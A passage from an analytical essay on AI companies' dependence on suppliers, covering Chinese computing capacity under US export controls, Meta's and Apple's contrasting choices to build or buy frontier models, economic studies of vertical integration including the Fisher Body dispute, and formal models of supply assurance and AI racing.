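The analysis began with satellite images of the cooling equipment. The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for powerful AI chips, about 286 MW in total. Water vapour and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that three of the four buildings were operating.

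Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after it is sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty space, since only about 76% of the racks in the area are reported to be in use. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together match about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that capacity.

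Epoch AI's 90% range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is only roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, if the estimate for that site is exact. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is a reasonable guide to the largest Chinese data centres.

China is short of chips, not electricity or land. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a new building with Ascend 950 chips opens. Horinger already uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip in a standard H100 server.

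A comparison of two sites does not measure all the computing available to each country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, a smaller gap than the one between the two sites. But those shares are based on where machines are located, so a data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese firm rents all of it.

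### A faster rival or a slower one

Huang has long argued that the US should not give up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling that a "disservice to our country". Nvidia would profit from sales to China, but there is also a serious argument for his view. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, Huawei gains customers who would otherwise have ignored it, and their money and engineers help it improve.

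Chinese firms' behaviour supports much of this. In 2023, after years of government support for domestic chips, the largest internet companies were still rushing to buy Nvidia's. DeepSeek later put its own engineers to work on Ascend software, which it would have had much less reason to do if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. In the earlier make-or-buy example, a firm would pay up to $5bn a year to build its own supply if the yearly chance of a cut-off were 5%, and up to $14bn a year if it were 50%.

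Others point out that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released the following year, included self-sufficiency in key components as a goal. Huawei introduced its Ascend chips before the US added the company to the Entity List. China was also expanding its computing capacity through a state programme called East Data West Computing. According to Hanso (2025) in *More Than Meets the AI*, the programme aimed for 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) in 2025.

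But a policy that began before October 2022 may still be partly a response to American restrictions. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) traces the industry's concern to 2019, when the US added Huawei to its Entity List and many Chinese technology companies realised that they could suddenly lose a chip or an operating system. That listing cut Huawei off from suppliers, so it supports the idea that fear of losing access drives firms to build their own technology. Only policies that predate the listing are good evidence that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway.

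Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the best test of how much it now values independence. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have more than seven times Horinger's capacity. They also nearly match all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, which equal about 690,000 H100s by Epoch AI's figures. China kept most of these chips out even though it was short of computing power. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales, or it may have expected Washington to change the rules again.

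The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese computing is stronger than the evidence that they increased the supply of Chinese chips. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because Chinese demand already exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. More orders do little to raise output when a manufacturer lacks memory and advanced production equipment, both of which the US restricts. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

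Some supporters of the controls probably overstate Huawei's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate, which implies that such an increase would take Huawei to about four times Nvidia's current output. The Council also argues, more plausibly, that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

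The controls have probably done more to advance software for Chinese chips and make developers willing to use them than to speed up the chips' production. This could matter a great deal later, because code that DeepSeek writes for Ascend will still be useful when Huawei can make more processors. For now Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes. It plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip of that kind until 2030.

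## Apple and Meta: buying a model or building one

Apple and Meta could each afford to buy a frontier model or build one. Neither had been cut off by a government, unlike the Chinese developers who had to look for other chips. Meta decided to spend $100bn or more on building its own model. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base its models on Gemini, which belongs to Google, the company that develops Android, the iPhone's main competitor.

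### Meta's experience of phone platforms

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter explaining why Meta let people download its Llama models. He wrote that one of his formative experiences had been building services "constrained by what Apple will let us build".

*Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) lists the disputes behind that sentence, some of which Meta brought on itself. In 2013 Facebook began updating its Android app outside Google's app store, and Google banned the practice. In 2019 Apple shut down a Facebook app that paid people, including teenagers, for sweeping access to the data on their phones. The most expensive change came in 2021, when Apple let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them. Meta said this would cost it about $10bn in 2022, roughly 9% of its revenue that year.

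Meta's Facebook app stayed on the iPhone in 2021 but earned less from each user, because Apple restricted what data apps could collect. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Apple exercised its residual rights.

Zuckerberg drew a lesson for AI in the letter, writing that he wanted Meta to have the best technology without getting locked into a closed system. He also warned other developers that a closed provider could change its model, alter its terms or stop serving them. But he was trying to persuade them to adopt Llama, so he had good reason to stress the danger of the alternatives.

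In October 2026, Zuckerberg gave different reasons for Meta to build its own model, neither of which involved a supplier. He said in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview, that superintelligence would help Meta run the company better and that its products need a particular mix of skills, such as understanding images and video.

### The superintelligence lab

Meta has had an AI research lab since 2013, but by 2025 the company was falling behind. Its Llama 4 model disappointed many developers that April. In June Meta paid $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple, some with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100m.

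In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. He also wanted to make sure "we're not underinvesting", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). He committed the $100bn to $200bn around the end of that year, before he had seen the new lab's models. The finance chief, Susan Li, warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

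Meta's capital spending has roughly doubled since then. It expected to spend $70bn to $72bn in 2025 (KPRC, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025) and $135bn to $145bn in 2026 (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $34.9bn, or 54% of its revenue. Its free cash flow fell from $10.6bn a year earlier to minus $2.1bn.

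These sums pay for more than a frontier model, because Meta also uses the same data centres to choose posts and advertisements for its apps. Meta still depends on suppliers. It rents cloud capacity, runs some models on Google's TPUs and buys Nvidia processors to use alongside its own MTIA chips.

Zuckerberg says a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50bn to $60bn to build and about $15bn a year to operate. At that rate Hyperion, a Louisiana site that Meta designed to reach five gigawatts, would cost $250bn to $300bn to build. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Meta has had no cloud customers to share such costs, but Wallace reports that it is now building a cloud business.

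### Which Muse models are open

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and Meta announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Muse Wonder followed in October as part of a push into AI agents (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). Meta (2026) called it "our first frontier model". By then Meta no longer published the parameters of all its main models.

| Release in 2026 | Model | Can anyone download the parameters? |
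|---|---|---|
| August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Yes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would allow this |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | No |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Yes, with limits on commercial use |

The details of Glimmer come from *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), and those of Spark 1.3 from *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Three days after launching Wonder, Meta called Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which would make little sense if Wonder were open too.

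Spark Open is still valuable to other developers, many of whom can use it for free. It uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time and can run on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But a firm that wants Meta's best model has to rely on Meta to keep supplying it, which is the kind of dependence Zuckerberg's letter warned about.

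In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta now offers an API, so it has more to lose by giving its best model away. Keeping Wonder closed suggests that openness was Meta's strategy for catching up, though it doesn't make Meta any more dependent on other companies.

### Apple's models and the late Siri

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June 2024. A model with about three billion parameters ran on the phone, and a larger one ran on Apple's servers. Apple also promised a version of its Siri assistant that could draw on personal information and act inside apps, but postponed it in March 2025.

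Siri could pass difficult questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT if the user agreed. LatestLY's *Apple and Google Announce Landmark Multi-Year AI Deal* describes the later agreement with Google as a strategic shift away from that arrangement. ChatGPT was an optional extra that Apple could remove without rebuilding Siri, whereas Gemini became part of how Apple makes its own models.

### The agreement with Google

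On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple said it chose Google because Google offered the most capable foundation. The companies did not disclose the terms, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1bn a year.

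Apple introduced the resulting five models on 8 June. Four run on Apple's own chips, either in its devices or in Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read a user's data.

| Model | Typical work | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Everyday tasks | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Dictation and expressive voices | Apple's most capable devices |
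| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Apple chips in Private Cloud Compute |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and agents | Nvidia processors in Google's cloud |

Apple still trains models, including some for its servers. It trained all five models from a common starting point on Google's TPUs, then specialised each one. Amar Subramanya, who leads Apple's AI work, is quoted by longform.social as saying that the first four were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation with Google's permission, which developers usually restrict tightly.

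Some of the engineering is clearly Apple's. Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, too many for a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps them in its slower flash storage. It loads a small selection of them for each request and uses only one to four billion at a time. When Apple's graders compared AFM 3 Cloud with the 2025 server model, they preferred the new model on 64.7% of text prompts and the older one on 8.7%, but Apple compared it only with its own earlier work.

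It is less clear how much Apple could do without Google. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, saying that Apple uses none of Google's assistant. He denies only that Siri is Google's product under another name. Neither company has said how much of the common starting point came from Gemini, and Apple has not yet shown that it can train a frontier model alone.

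Apple presents the models to customers under its own name, and AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data* (2026) reports that Google receives no Apple user data. If Google ended the agreement, the models on people's phones could run without Google's servers, but whether Apple could keep using them depends on the contract, which is private. Apple would have to host Cloud Pro elsewhere and find another frontier model to help train its next generation of models.

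### Why they chose differently

Control of the device probably matters most. Apple owns the iPhone, its operating system and its app store, so Google needs Apple's permission to reach iPhone users. Google paid Apple about $20bn in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US antitrust case against Google. With that much at stake, Google would be reckless to withdraw Gemini over a $1bn contract. Meta has no similar leverage over Google, and it reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

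Apple also had several willing suppliers. OpenAI was already providing ChatGPT, and press reports in 2025 described talks with Anthropic. Apple plans to let app developers use other companies' models through its software framework, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Meta could probably have found a supplier too, but Google competes with it for advertising and OpenAI competes with it for users of personal assistants, so both would have reason to withhold their best models.

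Money explains less than it might seem to. Apple's capital spending was only about $13bn in its 2025 financial year, but it spent around $90bn buying back its own shares, so it could have afforded a frontier programme. The low price of Gemini was a better reason not to have one. Suppose, with an invented figure, that such a programme would cost Apple $10bn a year. Building would then make sense only if

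$1bn + expected yearly loss from a cut-off > $10bn

If the yearly chance of a cut-off were 5%, Apple would have to expect a cut-off to cost it more than $180bn, or about 40% of its annual sales, to justify building its own model. Switching to OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly cost far less.

Apple can also tolerate a weaker model because it mainly sells devices. iPhone revenue reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, before Apple had released the improved Siri. A late or mediocre model would harm Meta more, because Meta depends on AI to choose the content and advertisements people see and now sells Muse as a product in its own right.

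Apple set platform rules that Meta had to follow, but it has also depended on other companies and has shown that it can build inputs it considers essential. It replaced Google's maps on the iPhone in 2012, reportedly after Google held back spoken directions, and began replacing Intel's processors in its Macs in 2020.

### Had Apple fallen behind?

Apple may have bought from Google simply because its own effort had failed. It had postponed Siri, and TechCentral.ie's *Apple turns to Google in multiyear AI collaboration* (2026) cites the "technical shortcomings" of Apple Intelligence. In July 2025 Apple also lost the head of its foundation-model team, Ruoming Pang, to Meta's new lab. Joux's *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* (2026) describes Apple as resigned to a risky deal that puts Gemini on every smartphone, whether Android or iPhone.

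This objection is largely right about why Apple needed help in 2026. But Meta had fallen behind too, so it doesn't explain why the two companies reacted so differently. Meta hired a new team and spent more than almost any other firm, while Apple signed a contract. In 2019, Microsoft had made a choice like Apple's.

Apple remains a good counterexample to the idea that depending on a competitor pushes a rich firm into the frontier race. It chose Google, a rival in phones, as its supplier when it could have paid for an alternative. But that choice may not last. Microsoft took six years to go from its first contract with OpenAI to publicly trying to build frontier models, and Apple is learning from Gemini in the meantime.

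### Phones or AI suppliers?

Zuckerberg complained about phone platforms, and no AI supplier had ever cut Meta off. Wallace writes only that Zuckerberg's wish to own every layer "may stem from" the rivalry with Apple and Google. A frontier model does not free Meta from that rivalry, because people still use Muse on phones that Apple and Google control.

Smart glasses would reduce Meta's dependence on phone platforms more directly. Yet Gerut reports that Meta plans to fund some of its AI work with money from Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses. That would be an odd choice if fear of phone platforms were the main motive, though the cuts may fall on virtual reality rather than glasses.

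The analogy with phones is still reasonable. If people start asking an AI agent to shop, search and read messages for them, its owner could decide which services they use, much as Apple decides what apps may do. If Meta rented such an agent from Google, it would again depend on another company's platform, as it did when Apple's rules cost it $10bn.

The timing of Meta's spending fits ordinary competition better than it fits the quarrel with Apple. The spending jumped after Llama 4 disappointed, four years after Apple's tracking change, and Zuckerberg justified it to investors as a way to lead the field. He would very probably have built frontier models without the quarrel, but it may have made him less willing to buy one when Meta's own fell short.

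## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Two of the seven cases each cover two firms that fared differently, so the comparison has nine rows. "Recorded fear" means a worry about the supplier that someone at the firm expressed before the firm responded.

| Firm | Input at risk | Substitutes | Recorded fear | Cut off? | Rival explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models | Few in 2022, more later | Yes, in a 2022 email | No | Cost, ambition | Own frontier models |
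| OpenAI | Microsoft's cloud | Other clouds, with Microsoft's consent until 2025 | Little | No | Shortage | Several cloud suppliers |
| Anthropic | Competitors' computing capacity | Several, often short of capacity | Little before the 2026 prospectus | No | Shortage | More suppliers, leased data centres |
| Five American chip designers | Nvidia's processors | AMD and other firms' custom chips | Little | No | Nvidia's prices | Own chips |
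| Windsurf | Claude | Gemini, other hosts of Claude | None reported | Yes, for about six weeks | Its own models came first | Coding models |
| Cursor | OpenAI's models | Claude, Gemini, Grok | None reported | Announced, then reversed | Cost | Coding models, sale to SpaceX |
| Chinese developers | Nvidia's best chips | Huawei's weaker chips | Yes | Yes, by the US government | Chinese industrial policy | Stockpiles, software for Huawei's chips |
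| Apple | A frontier model | Several willing suppliers | None reported | No | Buying was cheap | Models built with Google's help |
| Meta | Access to phone users | Almost none | Yes, about phone platforms | No | Ambition | Own frontier models, data centres |

None of these firms lost access to a model and then became a frontier developer to replace it. Windsurf and Cursor came closest to losing access, but neither could afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Microsoft and Meta could, but no model supplier had cut them off. Building a frontier model probably required a lot of money, but Apple had plenty and still bought from Google.

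### Four kinds of independence

Companies use "independence" to describe several different steps, and a firm can take one while remaining dependent in other ways. Microsoft, for example, trains its own models but uses Nvidia's processors to do it.

| Outcome | What it protects against | What can still fail | How well fear of a cut-off explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Refusal by one supplier | Both suppliers may be short at once | Fairly well |
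| Own infrastructure | A landlord taking capacity back | Chips, power and finance | Partly |
| Own chips | Nvidia's prices and waiting lists | Manufacturing and memory | Badly for American firms, better in China |
| Own frontier model | A model supplier's refusal or worse terms | Chips, data centres and staff | Badly |

Fear of dependence best explains why companies seek a second supplier. Anthropic's early work on software for several kinds of chip is an example, although a shortage of compute explains the size of its later contracts. Having a second supplier also weakens the case for building anything bigger, which may be one reason why this fear so rarely leads to a new frontier model.

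OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, so firms have built less of their own infrastructure than their announcements imply. Anthropic's leases from companies without a rival model suggest that it is concerned about competitors, but it needed the capacity anyway.

Nvidia's profit margin is a sufficient reason for American firms to design their own chips, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's work on Huawei's software. Refusals to supply chips, and the expectation of more, are a good explanation for that work but a weaker one for the origin of Huawei's chips, because the Ascend family is older than the US restrictions.

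Microsoft offers the most likely example of a frontier model built out of fear of a supplier, but for years after Nadella recorded his worry, the company accepted a contract that barred a full replacement. Meta's complaint was about phones, not models. Fear may have made both projects easier to approve, but neither clearly depended on it.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have much better data on older industries. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews studies of why firms make an input instead of buying it, in cars, aircraft parts, naval ships, chemicals, trucking and other industries. Most of the studies compare many inputs or transactions at one point in time to test whether firms integrate more often where investments are specific to one relationship.

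Lafontaine and Slade's review tabulates 25 results on specific investments. In 23 of them, more specific investment goes with more integration, and 18 of those are statistically significant. Only one significant result shows the opposite, for shoe manufacturers' move into retailing. Complicated inputs and uncertain conditions also tend to go with integration. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence "overwhelming".

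Few of these studies measured fear of being cut off. The nearest equivalent is what economists call temporal specificity, where a late delivery holds up everything that follows. All four results on it are positive and three are significant, including one from naval shipbuilding, where managers rated how important it was for each component to arrive on time. A company whose coding tool suddenly loses its model is in a similar position, though it can usually replace the model faster than a shipyard can replace a component.

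AI may differ because frontier developers are extremely research-intensive suppliers. According to one result in the review, British manufacturing firms were more likely to integrate when the buyer's industry did a lot of research, but less likely when the supplier's did. This fits Grossman and Hart's argument about suppliers' incentives.

The review acknowledges some weaknesses. Many studies relied on managers' answers to questionnaires, and some factors that seemed to cause integration may have resulted from it. Journals may also have preferred results that confirmed the theory. The review generally counts long contracts as buying, so by its standard OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio is not integration.

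A firm that owns a supplier may use little of what the supplier makes. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) found that about half of the American plants that could supply another part of their own firm reported shipping nothing internally. The data cover about 67,500 observations of such plants and 6.3 million shipments from 1993 and 1997.

The median plant kept less than 0.1% of its shipments by value inside the firm. At the 75th percentile the share was 7%, and 1.2% of plants shipped everything internally. These shares are probably too high, because Atalay and colleagues counted a shipment as internal if it went to any postcode where the firm owned a downstream plant.

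A firm might meet all its own needs and sell the rest, so Atalay and colleagues also compared internal shipments with what the downstream plants bought. In the median case, internal shipments equalled only 0.3% of those purchases. In 12 industries covered by Lafontaine and Slade's review, including cement, car parts and oil refining, the median plant kept 4.9% of its shipments inside the firm. The industries that economists chose to study were therefore unusual, but the median plant in them still sold most of its output to others.

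Atalay and colleagues propose that firms own several stages of production mainly to share management, knowledge and other intangible inputs. Some AI firms look similar. Amazon has promised much of its Trainium capacity to outside developers, and SpaceX rents processors to Anthropic while it develops Grok. Owning chips or data centres is therefore weak evidence that a company wanted a guaranteed supply for itself. But shipment data can't rule out that a firm owns a supplier as insurance and rarely uses it in normal years.

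*Supply Chain Risk* by Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang (2023) is the most useful study of the choice between finding a second source and building in-house. It found that when a firm's supply risk rose, the firm formed relationships with closer, domestic and industry-leading suppliers. Firms without financial constraints also became more likely to buy companies elsewhere in their supply chain. The published version (2024) measures this risk from the text of earnings calls and reports that it is higher for firms with fewer suppliers of an input.

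The AI cases broadly fit this pattern. Most firms that worried about a supplier looked for other suppliers, and only those with a lot of money could do much more. However, this measure of risk relies on what executives tell investors in earnings calls, so it has some of the same problems as the statements of AI companies.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

A firm's motives can remain uncertain even when there are good records, as in economists' favourite example of hold-up, General Motors' (GM) acquisition of Fisher Body. In 1919 GM agreed to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at Fisher's variable costs plus 17.6%, and bought 60% of the company. It acquired the remaining shares in 1926.

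In the account that Klein, Crawford and Alchian made famous, Fisher exploited this contract after demand for closed cars rose. The price formula added 17.6% to wages and transport costs, so Fisher earned more when those costs rose. Fisher supposedly used too many workers and refused to put its plants near GM's, until GM ended the problem by buying the company.

In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase (2000) argued that no hold-up took place. He found that the plants Fisher built from 1922 were close to GM's in Flint, Lansing, St. Louis and elsewhere. He found no evidence that Fisher deliberately produced inefficiently, and thought it implausible because Fisher had to compete for other carmakers' business. The Fisher brothers also held senior positions at GM, which kept promoting them.

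Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted much of the evidence about location. By his count, 12 of the 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought from 1919 to 1924 were near GM's. He wrote that the contract worked well in those years but broke down in 1925, when Fisher refused to build an important plant in Flint.

*Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) gives a more ordinary reason for that refusal. Fisher already had a huge factory 57 miles away in Detroit that also served other customers, such as Chrysler. By then the brothers' bonuses depended on GM's performance, so they had little to gain from overcharging GM.

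Klein later changed the date of the hold-up to 1922, within the period he had earlier described as working well. According to *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009), Fisher agreed to build plants near GM's only after GM paid half of the extra investment, while the price formula stayed the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant cost $10m and the formula gave Fisher $2m a year for its capital. If GM paid half the cost, Fisher would earn the same $2m on $5m, and its return would double from 20% to 40%.

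Coase knew that GM had paid for some of the plants, but he considered this normal for equipment that served one customer. His disagreement with Klein was therefore partly about what the same payment meant. The argument continued for years, and *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) describes Coase's complaint that economists relied on theory without checking the facts.

GM's control of Fisher is also in dispute. Until October 1924, GM's shares in Fisher were held in a trust that could not vote without Fisher's consent. Freeland argues that GM could have used its majority to stop any hold-up after that date. Klein replies that GM still had a legal duty to respect the interests of the minority shareholders, so it could not simply cancel a contract that favoured them.

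There is better evidence that GM feared losing Fisher. The historians Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury wrote that in 1919 GM "simply could not afford to have the Fishers fail to renew their contract", and Coase, who quotes them, considers their account essentially correct. GM responded by signing a long contract with Fisher and taking a large stake in it, much as Microsoft did with OpenAI a century later. GM didn't buy the rest of Fisher until 1926.

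Freeland thinks GM mainly wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, whose employment contracts were due to expire in 1924. It also wanted to coordinate the design of bodies and chassis, pay for new plants and keep Fisher's bodies from competitors. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) lists other researchers' explanations, including joint learning and better coordination of inventories.

GM still depended on the Fisher brothers after it bought Fisher Body. In 1934 they threatened to leave together, which William du Pont called "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game* (2020). Microsoft faced a similar problem with OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

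Klein, Coase and Freeland all drew on exhibits and testimony from the same antitrust case against GM and its shareholder Du Pont. Since three careful researchers still disagreed thoroughly about one merger, the exhibits in Musk v. Altman are unlikely to settle why Microsoft built its own models. But Nadella's email is better evidence than much of what supports the Fisher Body story, because he wrote it in the month he was worried, whereas Klein's early account relied on testimony that GM's former president, Alfred Sloan, gave almost 30 years after the events.

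### Missing cases and selected documents

The seven cases are well known because something happened in them. A firm that worried about its supplier, looked at the cost of replacing it and did nothing would rarely make the news. Leaving such firms out can make fear of dependence seem to influence firms more than it does.

Suppose 200 firms depend on a competitor's models and half of them fear a cut-off. Ten of the worried firms and eight of the others build their own model. Anyone who studied only the 18 builders would find that most had been afraid, yet fear raised the chance of building only from 8% to 10%. These figures are invented, and the true proportions are unknown. Almost none of the companies that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock can have trained a frontier model, but most could never afford to, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a rich firm would do.

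Outsiders also cannot see some of the ways a customer may respond to fear, such as negotiating a longer notice period, testing a fallback model every month or keeping its software easy to move. OpenAI described its right to cancel Cursor's contract only because it was exercising that right. Fear could therefore affect contracts and software much more than the public cases suggest.

How much fear is on record in each case depends partly on litigation. Musk's lawsuit made public the Microsoft emails that his lawyers selected, but no comparable collection exists for Apple's choice of Gemini or Amazon's decision to design chips. "None reported" in the comparison is therefore much weaker evidence that fear was absent at Apple than it would be for Microsoft.

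A company's public statements can understate or overstate how much it wants independence from a supplier. It may hide its distrust while it still needs the supplier, but it has reason to promise investors independence when it is raising money and to talk about building a replacement when it wants a discount.

The cases are not independent, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each appear in several of them as customers, suppliers or both. Most of the decisions also date from the boom that followed ChatGPT, when computing was scarce and suppliers were becoming competitors. Scarcity and competition grew together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decisions.

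A period of plentiful computing capacity would help to show whether Anthropic supports several kinds of chip because of shortage or because it fears depending on one supplier. If it kept paying engineers to support them all when any one supplier could meet its needs cheaply, shortage would no longer explain the expense. If it dropped all but the cheapest, fear of its suppliers was probably never the main reason.

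## Effects on the pace and size of the race

Fear of a supplier rarely leads a firm to become a frontier developer, but dependence can affect the AI race in other ways. A firm that takes over scarce capacity may leave its competitors short. Long contracts commit developers to paying for processors, which they then want to use. A cloud company can also finance several rival developers at once. Dependence can also slow a firm down. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, for example, once capped the size of the models Microsoft could train.

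More firms can join the race without making it faster. If they bid for a fixed number of chips, the price rises but the total computing power stays the same. The race speeds up only if factories make more chips or developers use the existing ones to build better models sooner.

### Scarce supply and the firms left outside

*Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance* (Bolton and Whinston, 1993) studies buyers who compete for an input in limited supply. Each buyer first invests in its own business, without a contract that settles who will get the input. One buyer may also merge with the supplier, which makes its own supply more secure but may make supply less secure for the others.

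Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier has one data centre to rent and that developers A and B both want it. Each is equally likely to turn out to have the better project, which would earn $14bn in the data centre, while the other would earn $10bn. The developer that gets the data centre pays what it was worth to the other. Before anyone knows which project is better, A can spend $0.8bn to make its own project earn $1bn more there.

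If the supplier is independent, A benefits from this spending only when it wins the data centre. Its expected gain is $0.5bn, so it does not spend the money. If A owns the supplier, it gains $1bn whichever company has the better project. A either earns the extra $1bn itself or charges B $1bn more, because A would now give up $11bn by letting B have the data centre.

| Expected profit | Independent supplier | Supplier owned by A |
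|---|---|---|
| A and the supplier together | $12.0bn | $12.2bn |
| B | $2.0bn | $1.5bn |
| Everyone | $14.0bn | $13.7bn |

A and the supplier gain $0.2bn from merging, so they have a private reason to merge even though B loses $0.5bn and the three firms together end up worse off. Bolton and Whinston conclude that explaining one firm's boundaries requires looking at the whole network of suppliers and buyers around it.

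The result doesn't show that integration is always excessive. If an independent supplier could take half of any extra value that A created, A might invest too little, and a merger could correct that. The model also has only one supplier.

AI developers usually have several suppliers. *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2014) examines a case closer to this, with two suppliers and two buyers. While both suppliers are independent, competition between them protects the buyers from hold-up. If one supplier merges with a buyer, it has a reason to offer the other buyer bad terms or poor service. The second supplier then faces less competition and can hold that buyer up. The buyer expects this and invests less.

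In both models, the integrated firm ends up investing more than its rival. The effect on the race as a whole is uncertain because one developer speeds up while another slows down. But the rival may also respond by securing its own supplier, and each such step can worry the remaining firms. Anthropic's leases from companies without rival models may partly be an early example of this response.

*Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) takes a more favourable view of integration. It considers a producer that needs many inputs and may fail to find one of them. If the producer needs six inputs and has a 95% chance of finding each, it will find all six about 74% of the time. If it owns three of the suppliers, it has to find only the other three, and its chance of success rises to about 86%. In this model, integration benefits society whenever the merger costs less than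 the disruption it prevents.

That argument works best where buyers struggle to find a suitable supplier. But AI developers know who makes advanced chips, and most of them depend on the same TSMC factories. Owning a data centre helps a firm get processors sooner, but it does not reduce the overall shortage.

### Capability, safety and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and there are no suppliers. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

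A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e, so the team gains ε · s · e/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

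s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams make each one less careful, because a team that rarely wins has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous.

The results change when teams know more. The table applies the formulas from the paper to two and five teams, with e at 0.5.

| What teams know | Disaster risk when μ = 1: two teams | Five teams | Disaster risk when μ = 6: two teams | Five teams |
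|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

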